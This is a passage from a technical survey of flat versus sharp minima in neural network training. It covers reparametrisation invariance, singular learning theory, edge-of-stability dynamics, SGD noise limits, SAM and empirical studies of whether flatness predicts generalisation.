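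*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) reports that training networks away from flatness delayed or reduced generalisation, and concludes that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation. But its training objective used B in place of κ. Opazo made 45 pairs of networks with the same predictions, where B was 100 times larger for one network than the other. After a single training step with B in the objective, the two networks in every pair made different predictions. With the mean row subtracted, their predictions still matched almost to machine precision.

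Opazo made the shifts large on purpose, and the mean row was small in ordinary trained networks. In longer runs on CIFAR-10, training with B still lowered test accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points, so large shifts alone do not explain the original effect. Whether exact relative flatness is necessary remains open. Even with the mean row subtracted, B is a loose bound, and it was over 100 times larger than κ in the networks where Opazo compared them.

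Opazo also found an error in a guarantee, based on B, about how far an input can move before the loss rises by a given amount. The guarantee relies on the slope of the loss being zero for each training example, but at a minimum only the average slope has to be zero. In a counterexample with three training examples, moving an input from 1 to 0.99 raised the loss by more than 210 times the stated limit.

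### Choosing how to measure distance

Rescaling moves a network to another point on the same landscape, while a change of coordinates describes the same point with different numbers. If the loss is w² and w = 10u, the loss becomes 100u² and its second derivative goes from 2 to 200. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) shows how to avoid this inconsistency by keeping track of the metric G, the rule for measuring distance, and using the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H instead of those of H, the matrix of second derivatives. A step of 1 in u has length 10 in w, so G = 10² = 100, and 200/100 gives back 2. This correction does not remove the difference between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), which comes from a symmetry rather than a change of coordinates.

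Fisher-based measures use a metric that depends on the function the network computes. The Fisher information matrix describes how quickly the network's predicted probabilities change as the weights move. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) describes one such measure, from Jang and colleagues, that is invariant both to changes of coordinates and to rescaling in ReLU networks. But Kristiadi and colleagues point out that in overparameterised networks the Fisher matrix gives some directions zero length, so it isn't a proper metric. In practice people add a small constant to it, which undermines its interpretation.

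A measure can also be invariant without being informative. With squared loss, at a minimum that fits every example, the Hessian is a constant multiple of the Fisher matrix for the training inputs. Their ratio is therefore the same in every direction where it exists, whatever function the network has learned.

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treats all weight settings related by a symmetry as one point and takes the trace of the Hessian on the resulting space. For the positive branch of the two-weight network, each point of this space is a value of p = ab, and the loss ½(p − 1)² has second derivative 1. This number depends on how one chooses to measure distance on the new space. Measuring distance by the change in 2p rather than p would give ¼. The approach can also handle smooth symmetries other than rescaling, such as rotations. Miyagawa's definition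 covers networks with a single output and squared loss that fit their training data exactly.

### Degenerate minima

A minimum is degenerate if its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. The loss may be constant in the corresponding direction, as it is along the curve ab = 1, or it may rise too slowly to make the second derivative nonzero. Some of this flatness comes only from how the weights represent the function, as *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

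The losses x² and x⁴ both have a minimum at zero, where their second derivatives are 2 and 0. The region where x² is below ε has length 2ε^(1/2), while for x⁴ the length is 2ε^(1/4). With ε = 0.0001, these lengths are 0.02 and 0.2. The x⁴ loss is lower than x² near zero but higher farther out. At x = 2, x⁴ is 16 and x² is 4.

Singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning in models with degenerate minima, measures degeneracy by how fast the low-loss volume shrinks. Within a small neighbourhood of the minimum,

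V(ε) ∝ ε^c,

sometimes with an extra factor that is a power of log(1/ε). The exponent c is the local learning coefficient, and a smaller c means a broader minimum. It is ½ for x² and ¼ for x⁴. A non-degenerate minimum with N weights has c = N/2, and a direction in which the loss is constant adds nothing. At both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the two-weight network, c is ½. Rescaling stretches or squeezes the neighbourhood by a constant factor, which doesn't affect the exponent, and restricting the volume to a neighbourhood keeps it finite.

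The coefficient describes the limit of very small ε, so it can mislead at practical scales. The loss 10⁸x⁴ also has c = ¼, but its low-loss region is wider than that of x² only when ε is below 10⁻⁸.

If several minima have equal loss, a Bayesian learner's probability concentrates on the one with the smallest coefficient as data accumulate. SGD doesn't always follow this prediction. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* describes experiments on landscapes with one or two weights. On one of them, a line of minima contained a single most degenerate point, and the loss curved upwards in the ordinary way on either side of the line. SGD noise pushed runs off the line, and the slope then carried them towards that point. On another landscape, the Hessian was zero everywhere along the line, and runs got stuck there even though there was no barrier. In these models, the noise near a minimum is proportional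 to the Hessian, so it vanishes in degenerate directions. It is unclear how far this applies to large networks, which often stop training before they reach a minimum.

### Discarded information and wide basins

Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, proposes a reason why some solutions have more flat directions than others. Suppose a network with N weights and one output fits k training examples exactly, with k smaller than N. For each example, the gradient of the output is the direction in weight space along which that output changes fastest. A small move at right angles to all k gradients leaves every training output unchanged to first order, so there are at least N − k flat directions. With squared loss, the rank of the Hessian is the number of independent gradients. A network with 10 weights and four examples has at least six flat directions, or at least seven if two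 of the gradients coincide.

Hebbar argues that gradients become dependent when the network discards information. If two inputs produce identical activations at some layer, the later layers process them identically, so their gradients can differ only for the earlier weights. ReLU units strengthen the effect, because a unit that outputs zero often makes gradients in earlier layers zero as well. Solutions that discard more of the differences between inputs should therefore tend to have more flat directions, and Hebbar expects training to reach such solutions from a larger set of starting points.

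The evidence for this last step is weak. In Hebbar's experiments, with about 20 weights and four examples, the number of flat directions did not predict well which solution training would find. Solutions with extra flat directions became less common as the networks were made more overparameterised, possibly because less flat solutions became more plentiful. One commenter objected that "information loss" may be little more than another name for dependent gradients. Another, Lucius Bushnaq, pointed out that the width of a basin also depends on the directions that are not flat. Two solutions with the same number of flat directions can differ greatly in how steeply the loss rises in the others.

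## Why gradient descent leaves sharp minima

People often say that SGD tends to settle in flat minima, but it is not obvious how it could, because each step uses only the gradient, which is zero at every minimum, flat or sharp. Experiments on batch size made the claim popular, and the best explanation for it came later.

### Small and large batches

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with batches of 256 examples, and again with batches containing 10% of the training data (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They used Adam both times and trained until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they let each weight w change by up to 0.001(|w| + 1), searched for the largest rise in loss, and expressed it as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

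| Network and data | Test accuracy, batch 256 | Test accuracy, batch 10% | Sharpness, batch 256 | Sharpness, batch 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
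| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so training with large batches still fit the data. But it led to minima that were about 9 to 220 times sharper by this measure, and to lower test accuracy.

Keskar and colleagues proposed that noise in small-batch gradients pushes a run out of sharp basins. To test this, they saved a small-batch run after each of 100 passes through the data and continued training from every saved point with large batches. Training from the early points ended at sharp minima with poor test accuracy. Training from later points ended at flatter minima with better test accuracy, so large-batch training can stay in a flat region once small-batch training has reached it.

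Sharp minima did not always have lower accuracy, however. When Keskar and colleagues added randomly shifted, rotated and mirrored images to the training data, the deep CIFAR-100 network reached 65.9% accuracy with large batches and 63.1% with small ones. The large-batch minimum still had a sharpness of 271.

The comparison changed the number of updates as well as the noise. One pass through CIFAR-10 takes about 195 updates with batches of 256 but 10 with batches of 5,000. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, suspected that the number of updates was the real cause. They compared batches of 4,096 with batches of 128 (256 for the Wide ResNet) and made three changes to the large-batch runs, one after another. First they raised the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of batch sizes. Then they changed batch normalisation, which standardises activations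 using averages over the current batch, to use groups of 128 examples instead. Finally they trained for longer, so that both runs made the same number of updates.

| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | + learning rate | + normalisation | + equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 86.1% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
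| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.3% | 51.5% | 57.4% | 57.5% | 63.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.7% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 71.2% | 73.6% |

Large batches therefore do not have to reduce accuracy. But this result is weaker evidence against the role of noise than it looks, because Hoffer and colleagues chose the higher learning rate to keep the noise the same. The variance of the noise in an update is proportional to η²/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. They also reported accuracy and distance travelled rather than sharpness. The distance from the starting weights grew with the logarithm of the number of updates, and they argued that a run needs many updates at a high learning rate to reach wide minima.

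### The largest curvature a learning rate allows

Flatness can matter to gradient descent because its steps have a finite length. Near a minimum, take an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue λ, and let e be the distance from the minimum in that direction. The loss is higher than at the minimum by about ½λe² and its slope is λe, so one step of gradient descent gives

e ← e − ηλe = (1 − ηλ)e.

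If the sharpness λ is below 1/η, where η is the learning rate, the error shrinks steadily. Between 1/η and 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it. Above 2/η, each step lands farther away on the other side. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl whose largest eigenvalue is 20. A learning rate of 0.09 multiplies the error in the steepest direction by −0.8 at each step, so the run converges. With a learning rate of 0.11, the factor is −1.2 and the run diverges. Gradient descent can therefore settle only at minima whose sharpness is at most 2/η.

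In the two-weight network, a minimum has sharpness a² + b², and gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 is stable only where the sharpness is below 20. It can settle at (1, 1), which has sharpness 2, because each step multiplies the error by 0.8. Near (10, 0.1), the sharpness is 100.01 and each step multiplies the error by about −9, so gradient descent moves away from the minimum.

A run that leaves a sharp minimum does not always reach a flatter one. From (10, 0.101), the overshoots grow until the weights increase without limit. From (5, 0.21), close to a minimum with a sharpness of 25, the run also starts to oscillate, and within twelve steps the loss rises from 0.001 to about 8.4. But then it settles near (3.57, 0.28), where the sharpness is about 12.8. To see why, write r = ab − 1 for the error in the output. One step of gradient descent changes the weights so that

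a² − b² ← (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²).

Since ab = 1 at every minimum, a minimum is flatter when a² and b² are closer together. Small errors hardly change the gap between a² and b², but large oscillations shrink it. If ηr exceeds √2, the gap grows instead, as in the run from (10, 0.101).

The limit can also prevent gradient descent from settling at any weights that produce a given function. If the desired output were 11 instead of 1, every minimum would satisfy ab = 11 and so have a sharpness of at least 22. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 could not settle at any of these minima, even though they all fit the data exactly.

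Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025) demonstrate a similar effect in *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*. They used gradient descent to fit a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units to 30 noisy points. The network's output is a curve made of straight pieces, and larger learning rates, from 0.01 up to 0.5, gave curves with fewer pieces.

### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues measured sharpness throughout full-batch training, where each step uses the gradient over all the training examples. Sharpness nearly always kept rising while it was below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. They call this progressive sharpening. When they trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with almost infinitely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping sharpness below 2/η throughout would require a learning rate of less than 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, compared with the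 329 steps that training took at a learning rate of 0.16.

Cohen and colleagues studied this limit in a smaller network, with a learning rate η of 0.01 and so a sharpness limit of 2/η = 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, a little farther each time. The swings were at first too small to affect the loss much, but after about 215 steps the loss jumped. The run then recovered instead of diverging. From then on, the loss rose and fell over short periods but declined over long ones, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. This regime is called the edge of stability, and Cohen and colleagues found it across a range of architectures, including a transformer trained on text. It also appears with momentum, where each step includes a fraction β of the previous one, although in the most common version the limit is (2 +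 2β)/η.

In another run, the learning rate was lowered from 2/200 to 2/300 after training had reached the edge of stability. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped only at the new limit of 300, so the higher learning rate had been keeping it from rising.

Rising sharpness alone does not show that a method favours sharp minima. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) points out that training may only have started somewhere flatter than any minimum. In the two-weight network, a run from (0.5, 0.5) sharpens from 0.75 to 2 on its way to (1, 1), the flattest minimum. But the VGG network did have flatter solutions, since a learning rate of 0.16, which limits sharpness to 12.5, trained it to the same accuracy. Full-batch gradient descent with tiny steps still ended at a sharper one. The learning rate limits sharpness, and sharpness usually rises to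 that limit during training, so "prefers flat minima" describes this method poorly.

With cross-entropy loss, however, sharpness often falls at the end of training as the network's predictions become confident. Progressive sharpening is also weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. Cohen and colleagues did not know why progressive sharpening happens.

### How the swings limit the sharpness

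On an exact quadratic bowl, a run above the sharpness limit would diverge. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains why this usually doesn't happen in a neural network. Suppose a run is swinging from side to side across a valley with sharpness S. At distance x from the valley floor, the loss is ½Sx² higher than on the floor. This extra loss is smaller where S is smaller, so gradient descent also pushes the run along the valley towards lower sharpness. The push is proportional to x², so it is negligible for small swings and strong for large ones. A quadratic approximation misses it because it treats S as constant.

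Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Damian and colleagues approximate the process by two equations:

x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(α − ½βx²).

Here α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. The equations produce a cycle:

1. While the swings are small, the sharpness rises by about ηα per step.
2. Above 2/η, the swings grow. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a sharpness of 210, they grow by 10% per step.
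3. When x exceeds √(2α/β), the push towards flatter ground outweighs progressive sharpening, and the sharpness falls.
4. Below 2/η, the swings shrink and the cycle begins again.

Meanwhile, gradient descent keeps reducing the loss in the other directions. Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it closely follows the path of a method that minimises the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. They assumed progressive sharpening rather than explaining it, and allowed only one unstable direction at a time. The second assumption is doubtful late in training, because Cohen and colleagues saw the next few eigenvalues also rise to about 2/η.

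The theory also has to explain why networks usually finish training with sharpness just below the limit of 2/η, while the two-weight run from (5, 0.21) ended far below it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that such a gap is common in matrix factorisation, the family of problems that includes the two-weight network. They constructed a simple function on which gradient descent does end close to 2/η, and proved why, at least for starting points in a large region around the function's minima.

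In a 2026 paper, Lawrence Wang and Stephen Roberts found that the directions of greatest curvature rotate during training (summarised in the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*). They argue that when training becomes unstable, this rotation helps move a run to flatter regions.

### What batch noise adds

Under SGD, higher learning rates and smaller batches lead to lower sharpness, but the sharpness does not settle at 2/η or any other value that can be calculated from the learning rate and batch size. In *The alignment property of SGD noise*, Wu, Wang and Su (2022) derive a limit on sharpness that depends on both, for networks that can interpolate their training data and use squared loss.

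The noise in such a network has two important properties. It grows with the loss, because examples with larger errors have larger gradients. It is also concentrated in the steep directions, which are the ones in which small changes to the weights alter the outputs most. A random disturbance near a sharp minimum therefore raises the loss, which increases the noise, which raises the loss further. Wu, Wang and Su show that after one step the expected loss is at least

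(μη²‖H‖²/B) × current loss.

Here μ measures how well the noise lines up with the curvature, and ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. If the factor in brackets is greater than 1, the expected loss grows exponentially. SGD can therefore stay near a minimum only if

‖H‖ ≤ (1/η)√(B/μ).

In the small convolutional networks tested, μ was close to 1. With μ = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128, ‖H‖ can be at most 113. Full-batch gradient descent only requires each eigenvalue to be at most 20, so in a network with a million weights ‖H‖ could in principle reach 20,000. For a single steep direction, the noise limit is weaker than 2/η unless the batch has fewer than four examples. But it stops a minimum from having many steep directions at once. In this example, at most 32 eigenvalues could be as large as 20.

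Wu, Wang and Su tested the prediction by running gradient descent almost to a minimum and then switching to SGD with the same learning rate. The minimum was stable without noise, so only SGD's noise could cause an escape. In their smaller networks, SGD reached a region of high loss within ten steps. They also saw exponential escape in VGG-19 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. By contrast, noise of a fixed size could raise the expected loss only in proportion to the number of steps.

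Their proofs that noise lines up with curvature cover only linear networks and networks with fixed random features. For other networks, the evidence comes from measurements. The limit applies close to a minimum, so it shows where SGD cannot stay but not where it goes next.

Whether SGD can stay at a minimum also depends on whether the examples share their steep directions. Suppose the loss on each of 100 examples has curvature λ in one direction, and SGD uses one example at a time with a learning rate of 0.1. If all the examples share that direction, the sharpness of the full loss is also λ. Every step multiplies the error in that direction by 1 − 0.1λ, so SGD is stable for λ up to 20. If each example has its own direction, the sharpness of the full loss is only λ/100, and full-batch gradient descent is stable for λ up to 2,000. But SGD still multiplies the error in an example's direction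 by 1 − 0.1λ whenever it draws that example, so λ still can't exceed 20, and the sharpness of the full loss can't exceed 0.2.

A network that memorises each example with a separate unit resembles the second case. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) develops this idea into a general condition and argues that the condition steers SGD towards solutions that reuse the same features for many examples. In their analysis, adding equal random noise in all directions makes a run leave unstable minima faster but does not change which minima are stable. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method designed to find flat minima, has a stricter limit than SGD.

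These limits concern the end of training, but a run may settle into one valley much earlier. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Transient Learning Dynamics Drive Escape from Sharp Valleys in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST images with SGD. At various points they copied the network and finished training the copy with full-batch gradient descent, to find out which valley the run was in. Early copies ended in sharp valleys with high test loss, and later copies in flatter ones with lower test loss. Copies made after the training loss had fallen below about 0.1 all ended in nearly the same place. Smaller batches delayed this point and led to flatter minima. The timing fits Frankle and colleagues' finding that where a run will end up is fixed early, though a network this small may have simpler valleys than a large one.

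### Drift under noisy labels

When a network fits every training example exactly, each example's gradient is zero, so batch noise disappears. But if the labels change randomly at each step, some noise always remains and can move the weights along a connected set of minima.

In the two-weight network, for example, the minimum at (4, ¼) has a sharpness of about 16. It is stable at a learning rate of 0.1, so without noise a run that starts there stays there. If the desired output at each step is 0.9 or 1.1 at random instead of 1, the error r is no longer zero, and its mean square is at least 0.01. Each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², so the gap between a² and b² shrinks by at least 0.01% per step on average. This slow shrinking continues until the weights fluctuate around (1, 1), the minimum with the lowest Hessian trace.

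Results for larger networks are similar. Wu, Wang and Fazel report that, under suitable assumptions, if SGD with this kind of label noise converges, the trace of the Hessian is at most a constant divided by η. This limits both the sharpness and the total curvature in all other directions. With other kinds of noise, the limit depends on how the noise is distributed, which matters when a network has several outputs.

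### Full-batch training without the noise

A network can generalise well without batch noise. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch and reached 95.68% accuracy, about the same as a well-tuned SGD run. The full-batch run still altered the images at random, but accuracy stayed above 95% when they removed this randomness too.

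They needed several changes to achieve this, including more steps, a tight cap on the size of the gradient and an explicit penalty. The penalty came from earlier work showing that SGD with a small but finite learning rate behaves on average as if it were minimising

L(θ) + (η/4) × the average of ‖∇L_B(θ)‖² over batches B,

where L_B is the loss on one batch. The second term is large when the gradients of different batches are large, even if they cancel in the full gradient. Ordinary full-batch training has only one batch, so its penalty is (η/4)‖∇L‖², which is zero at every minimum and can't distinguish between them.

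Geiping and colleagues showed that randomness is unnecessary for good generalisation, but partly by adding its average effect to the loss. Their default full-batch runs found sharp minima and generalised poorly, while the modified runs found flatter ones. This fits the idea that SGD's bias towards flatness helps, but they also changed the length of training and capped the gradients, so the results do not show that flatness itself was the reason. Full-batch training also takes far more computation, so SGD remains the practical choice.

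### When batch noise leads to sharper minima

Xu and colleagues used the same penalty to ask whether SGD always favours flatness. They studied linear networks of any depth, trained on a linear teacher's outputs with random noise added. They assumed that, at small learning rates, SGD ends at the loss minimum with the smallest penalty. This let them calculate the exact sharpness of that minimum, measured by the trace of the Hessian.

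The flattest minimum has the smallest penalty when the noise is uncorrelated between outputs and equally strong in each. If some outputs are noisier than others, SGD ends at a sharper minimum. A network with two independent inputs, two hidden units and two outputs shows the reason. Each output should copy one input. Hidden unit 1 receives input 1 with weight 1/a₁ and passes it to output 1 with weight a₁, and hidden unit 2 does the same for the second pair. If the inputs have variance 1, the trace is

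2(a₁² + a₂² + 1/a₁² + 1/a₂²).

Its lowest value is 8, when a₁ = a₂ = 1. If the noise in the two outputs has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the penalty is proportional to

2(σ₁²a₁² + σ₂²a₂²) + (σ₁² + σ₂²)(1/a₁² + 1/a₂²).

When the outputs are equally noisy, the penalty is proportional to the trace, so minimising one minimises the other. But suppose output 2 is ten times noisier than output 1. Its noise also disturbs the unused connection from hidden unit 1 to output 2, and disturbs it more when unit 1 is more active. Making a₁ larger reduces that activity, and adds little to the penalty elsewhere because output 1 has so little noise. The penalty is smallest at a₁² ≈ 7.1 and a₂² ≈ 0.71, where the trace is 18.7, more than twice its minimum. For very deep networks with the same tenfold imbalance, the exact formula of Xu and colleagues gives a trace about three times its minimum.

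The researchers also found that trained non-linear networks, including a transformer, ended in sharper minima when the label noise was more unequal. In the linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening, so batch noise was causing it. They suggest that language models may sharpen in the same way, because some words are much easier to predict than others.

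The earlier results on label noise are consistent with this, because they concern networks with a single output, where noise can't be unequal between outputs. The exact solution applies only at small learning rates and leaves out the edge of stability. At an ordinary learning rate, the sharpest minima in the model would exceed 2/η, and training could not stay at them. Xu and colleagues say that very large learning rates might suppress the sharpening altogether, but they leave the question open.

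## Whether flat minima generalise better

A high learning rate keeps gradient descent out of very sharp minima, but this helps explain good test accuracy only if flatter minima generalise better. The two main theoretical arguments that they do are based on the number of digits needed to write down the weights and on adding random noise to them.

### Fewer digits per weight

In a flat region, a small error in a weight hardly changes the loss, so rough values of the weights are good enough. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that a flat minimum is therefore simple, meaning it has a short description. Suppose a weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If the loss stays low when the weight is off by up to 0.25, four values are enough to cover the range, and specifying one of them takes 2 bits. If the weight can be off by only 0.001, covering the range takes 1,000 values, and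 specifying one takes about 10 bits.

The inequality that Wilson uses, in which every function h has a share of belief P(h), can limit the test error of a function with a short description. A function described in k bits can have a share of 2⁻ᵏ. Leaving out the small term for δ, its test error then exceeds its training error by at most √(k ln 2 / 2n), where n is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples and 1,000 weights, this limit is 0.26 at 10 bits per weight and 0.12 at 2 bits. For a million weights it is 2.6 even at one bit each, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

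*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not think flatness was enough by itself and also wanted a minimum to be equally flat for every weight. The bits needed to describe the weights add up over all of them, so a few very flat directions can't make up for many sharp ones.

### Noise on the weights

The PAC-Bayes bound applies to a random network instead of a single trained one. Choose a distribution P over weights, called the prior, before seeing any data. After training, add independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every weight, which gives a distribution Q centred on the trained weights θ. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

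average test loss under Q ≤ average training loss under Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / 2n].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. If P is a Gaussian centred on zero with the same variance as Q, the divergence equals ‖θ‖²/(2σ²).

Flatness enters through the average training loss. Let ε be the noise, and approximate the loss near θ by its slope and curvature. Each εᵢ averages to zero, so the slope term disappears. The product εᵢεⱼ averages to σ² when i = j and to zero otherwise, so only the diagonal of the Hessian remains, and the loss rises on average by (σ²/2) Tr(H). The bound is then about

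L(θ) + (σ²/2) Tr(H) + √[(‖θ‖²/2σ² + log(2√n/δ)) / 2n].

More noise increases the second term and reduces the third. As *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains, the bound is tighter at a flat minimum because the noise can be large while the loss stays low. Take a network with zero training loss, 50,000 training examples and ‖θ‖² = 100. If the trace is 10, the best σ is about 0.13 and the bound is about 0.26. If the trace is 1,000, the best σ is about 0.03 and the bound is about 1.2, which is useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. (The prior also depends on σ, so one has to fix σ in advance or pay a small price for trying several values.)

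Besides flatness, the bound depends on the size of the weights through its third term, so a flat minimum with large weights can have a worse bound than a sharper one with small weights. Because the noise is chosen to be equal on every weight, rescaling the weights can change the bound even when the network still computes the same function. The trace formula requires the loss to be nearly quadratic over distances as large as the noise. The bound also covers only the average test loss of the noisy networks, so applying it to the trained network requires assuming that noise does not improve the test loss on average. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a network with a worse bound may still have a lower test loss.

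### Training for flatness

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, used a bound of this kind to design SAM. Their version replaces the average over noise with the worst case within a radius ρ:

test loss ≤ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε) + h(‖θ‖²/ρ²),

where h is an increasing function. They replaced h with ordinary weight decay and minimised the result. Finding the exact worst point would be too slow, so each update approximates it:

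1. Compute the gradient g on a batch.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient at that point.
4. Go back to θ and take an ordinary descent step using the gradient from step 3.

SAM needs two gradients per update instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation. Among minima with equal loss, the flatter ones have a lower worst nearby loss, so SAM favours them. In the two-weight network with ρ = 0.05, the worst nearby loss is 0.020 at (4, ¼) and 0.0025 at (1, 1), although the ordinary loss is zero at both.

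SAM reduced test error on nearly every task that Foret and colleagues tried. For the CIFAR results below, they let ordinary training make up to twice as many passes through the data as SAM. The ImageNet figures are the best from runs of up to 400 passes.

| Network and data | Test error, SGD | Test error, SAM |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 16.5% |
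| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| PyramidNet with strong regularisation, CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.3% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.4% |

The gains were largest when the training data contained wrong labels. With 40% label noise on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 68.8% with SGD and 93.4% with SAM. But Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images and does not aim for flat minima, reached 91.5%.

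Foret and colleagues found that SAM reached a flatter minimum in the network they checked, a WideResNet whose largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 24 after ordinary training and 1 after SAM. But the flatter training loss may not be why accuracy improved. To run SAM, they split each batch into groups and computed a separate uphill step for each group. Test accuracy tended to improve as the groups got smaller, and sharpness measured on small groups also predicted generalisation better. The bound that motivated SAM is about the loss over the whole training set, so it doesn't explain either result.

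### Comparing thousands of networks

Almost all generalisation bounds are too loose to guarantee anything about practical networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues therefore tested how well 40 measures ranked real networks by generalisation. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on small images. Their main analysis covered 2,187 combinations of seven training and design choices, with three options for each, and they stopped every run at about the same training loss.

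They scored each measure by its rank correlation with the generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error. A pair of networks counts as +1 if the one with the higher measure has the larger gap and −1 if it has the smaller gap, and the score is the average over all pairs. Sharpness relative to the size of the weights scored highest, at 0.48, which means it ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. The number of weights scored −0.18, although classical bounds on the gap grow with the number of weights.

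Jiang and colleagues also looked at networks that differed in only one choice. The second column below ranks networks by the choice itself, following common beliefs (for example, that a higher learning rate gives a smaller gap).

| What differs | Known choice alone | Sharpness | Sharpness relative to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Dropout | 0.97 | −0.36 | 0.15 |
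| Learning rate | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Depth | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Optimiser | −0.06 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Width | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

When the learning rate varies, sharpness predicts the generalisation gap well, but hardly better than the learning rate itself does. Since a higher learning rate also lowers sharpness, it could cause both the flatness and the smaller gap. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, almost always reduced the gap, but ordinary sharpness tended to rise as the gap shrank, so flatness by this measure does not explain why dropout works.

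To separate sharpness from its possible causes, Jiang and colleagues tested how well it predicts which of two networks has the larger generalisation gap when up to two hyperparameters are already known. In the least favourable case, the best sharpness measure removed about 5% of the remaining uncertainty, and no other measure did better. For comparison, the true gap with random noise of 2 percentage points added removed 16%.

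A follow-up, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), argued that averages like these hide failures. It tested 24 of the measures in many separate settings. Each measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction.

The correlation was weaker still in larger and newer networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness, which rescaling can't change, in 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. They also fine-tuned pre-trained image and text models. Sharpness mostly followed training settings such as the learning rate, which could improve or worsen test error depending on the task. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data that differed from the training distribution, where people had expected flat minima to be especially useful.

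The 56 transformers had the same architecture and training images but differed in dropout, weight decay and how strongly the images were altered during training. Jiang and colleagues did not alter their images. This difference may explain part of the disagreement, because regularisation can improve a network without making its minimum flatter.

### Flat solutions that memorise

A sharp network that generalises well weakens the correlation between flatness and generalisation, but flat networks could still all generalise well. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) tests this on two-layer ReLU networks, using the trace of the Hessian to measure sharpness. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the desired output is the product of the first two.

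If the hidden units have no biases, all the flattest networks that fit the training data generalise, with an error that falls roughly as d/n. This is no longer true with biases, because a bias can keep a unit at zero until its input passes a threshold. Each training example can then have its own unit, which is active only for that example. The resulting network fits the training data perfectly but outputs zero for everything else. A different network uses only four units, one for each combination of signs in the first two numbers of the input, and always gives the right output.

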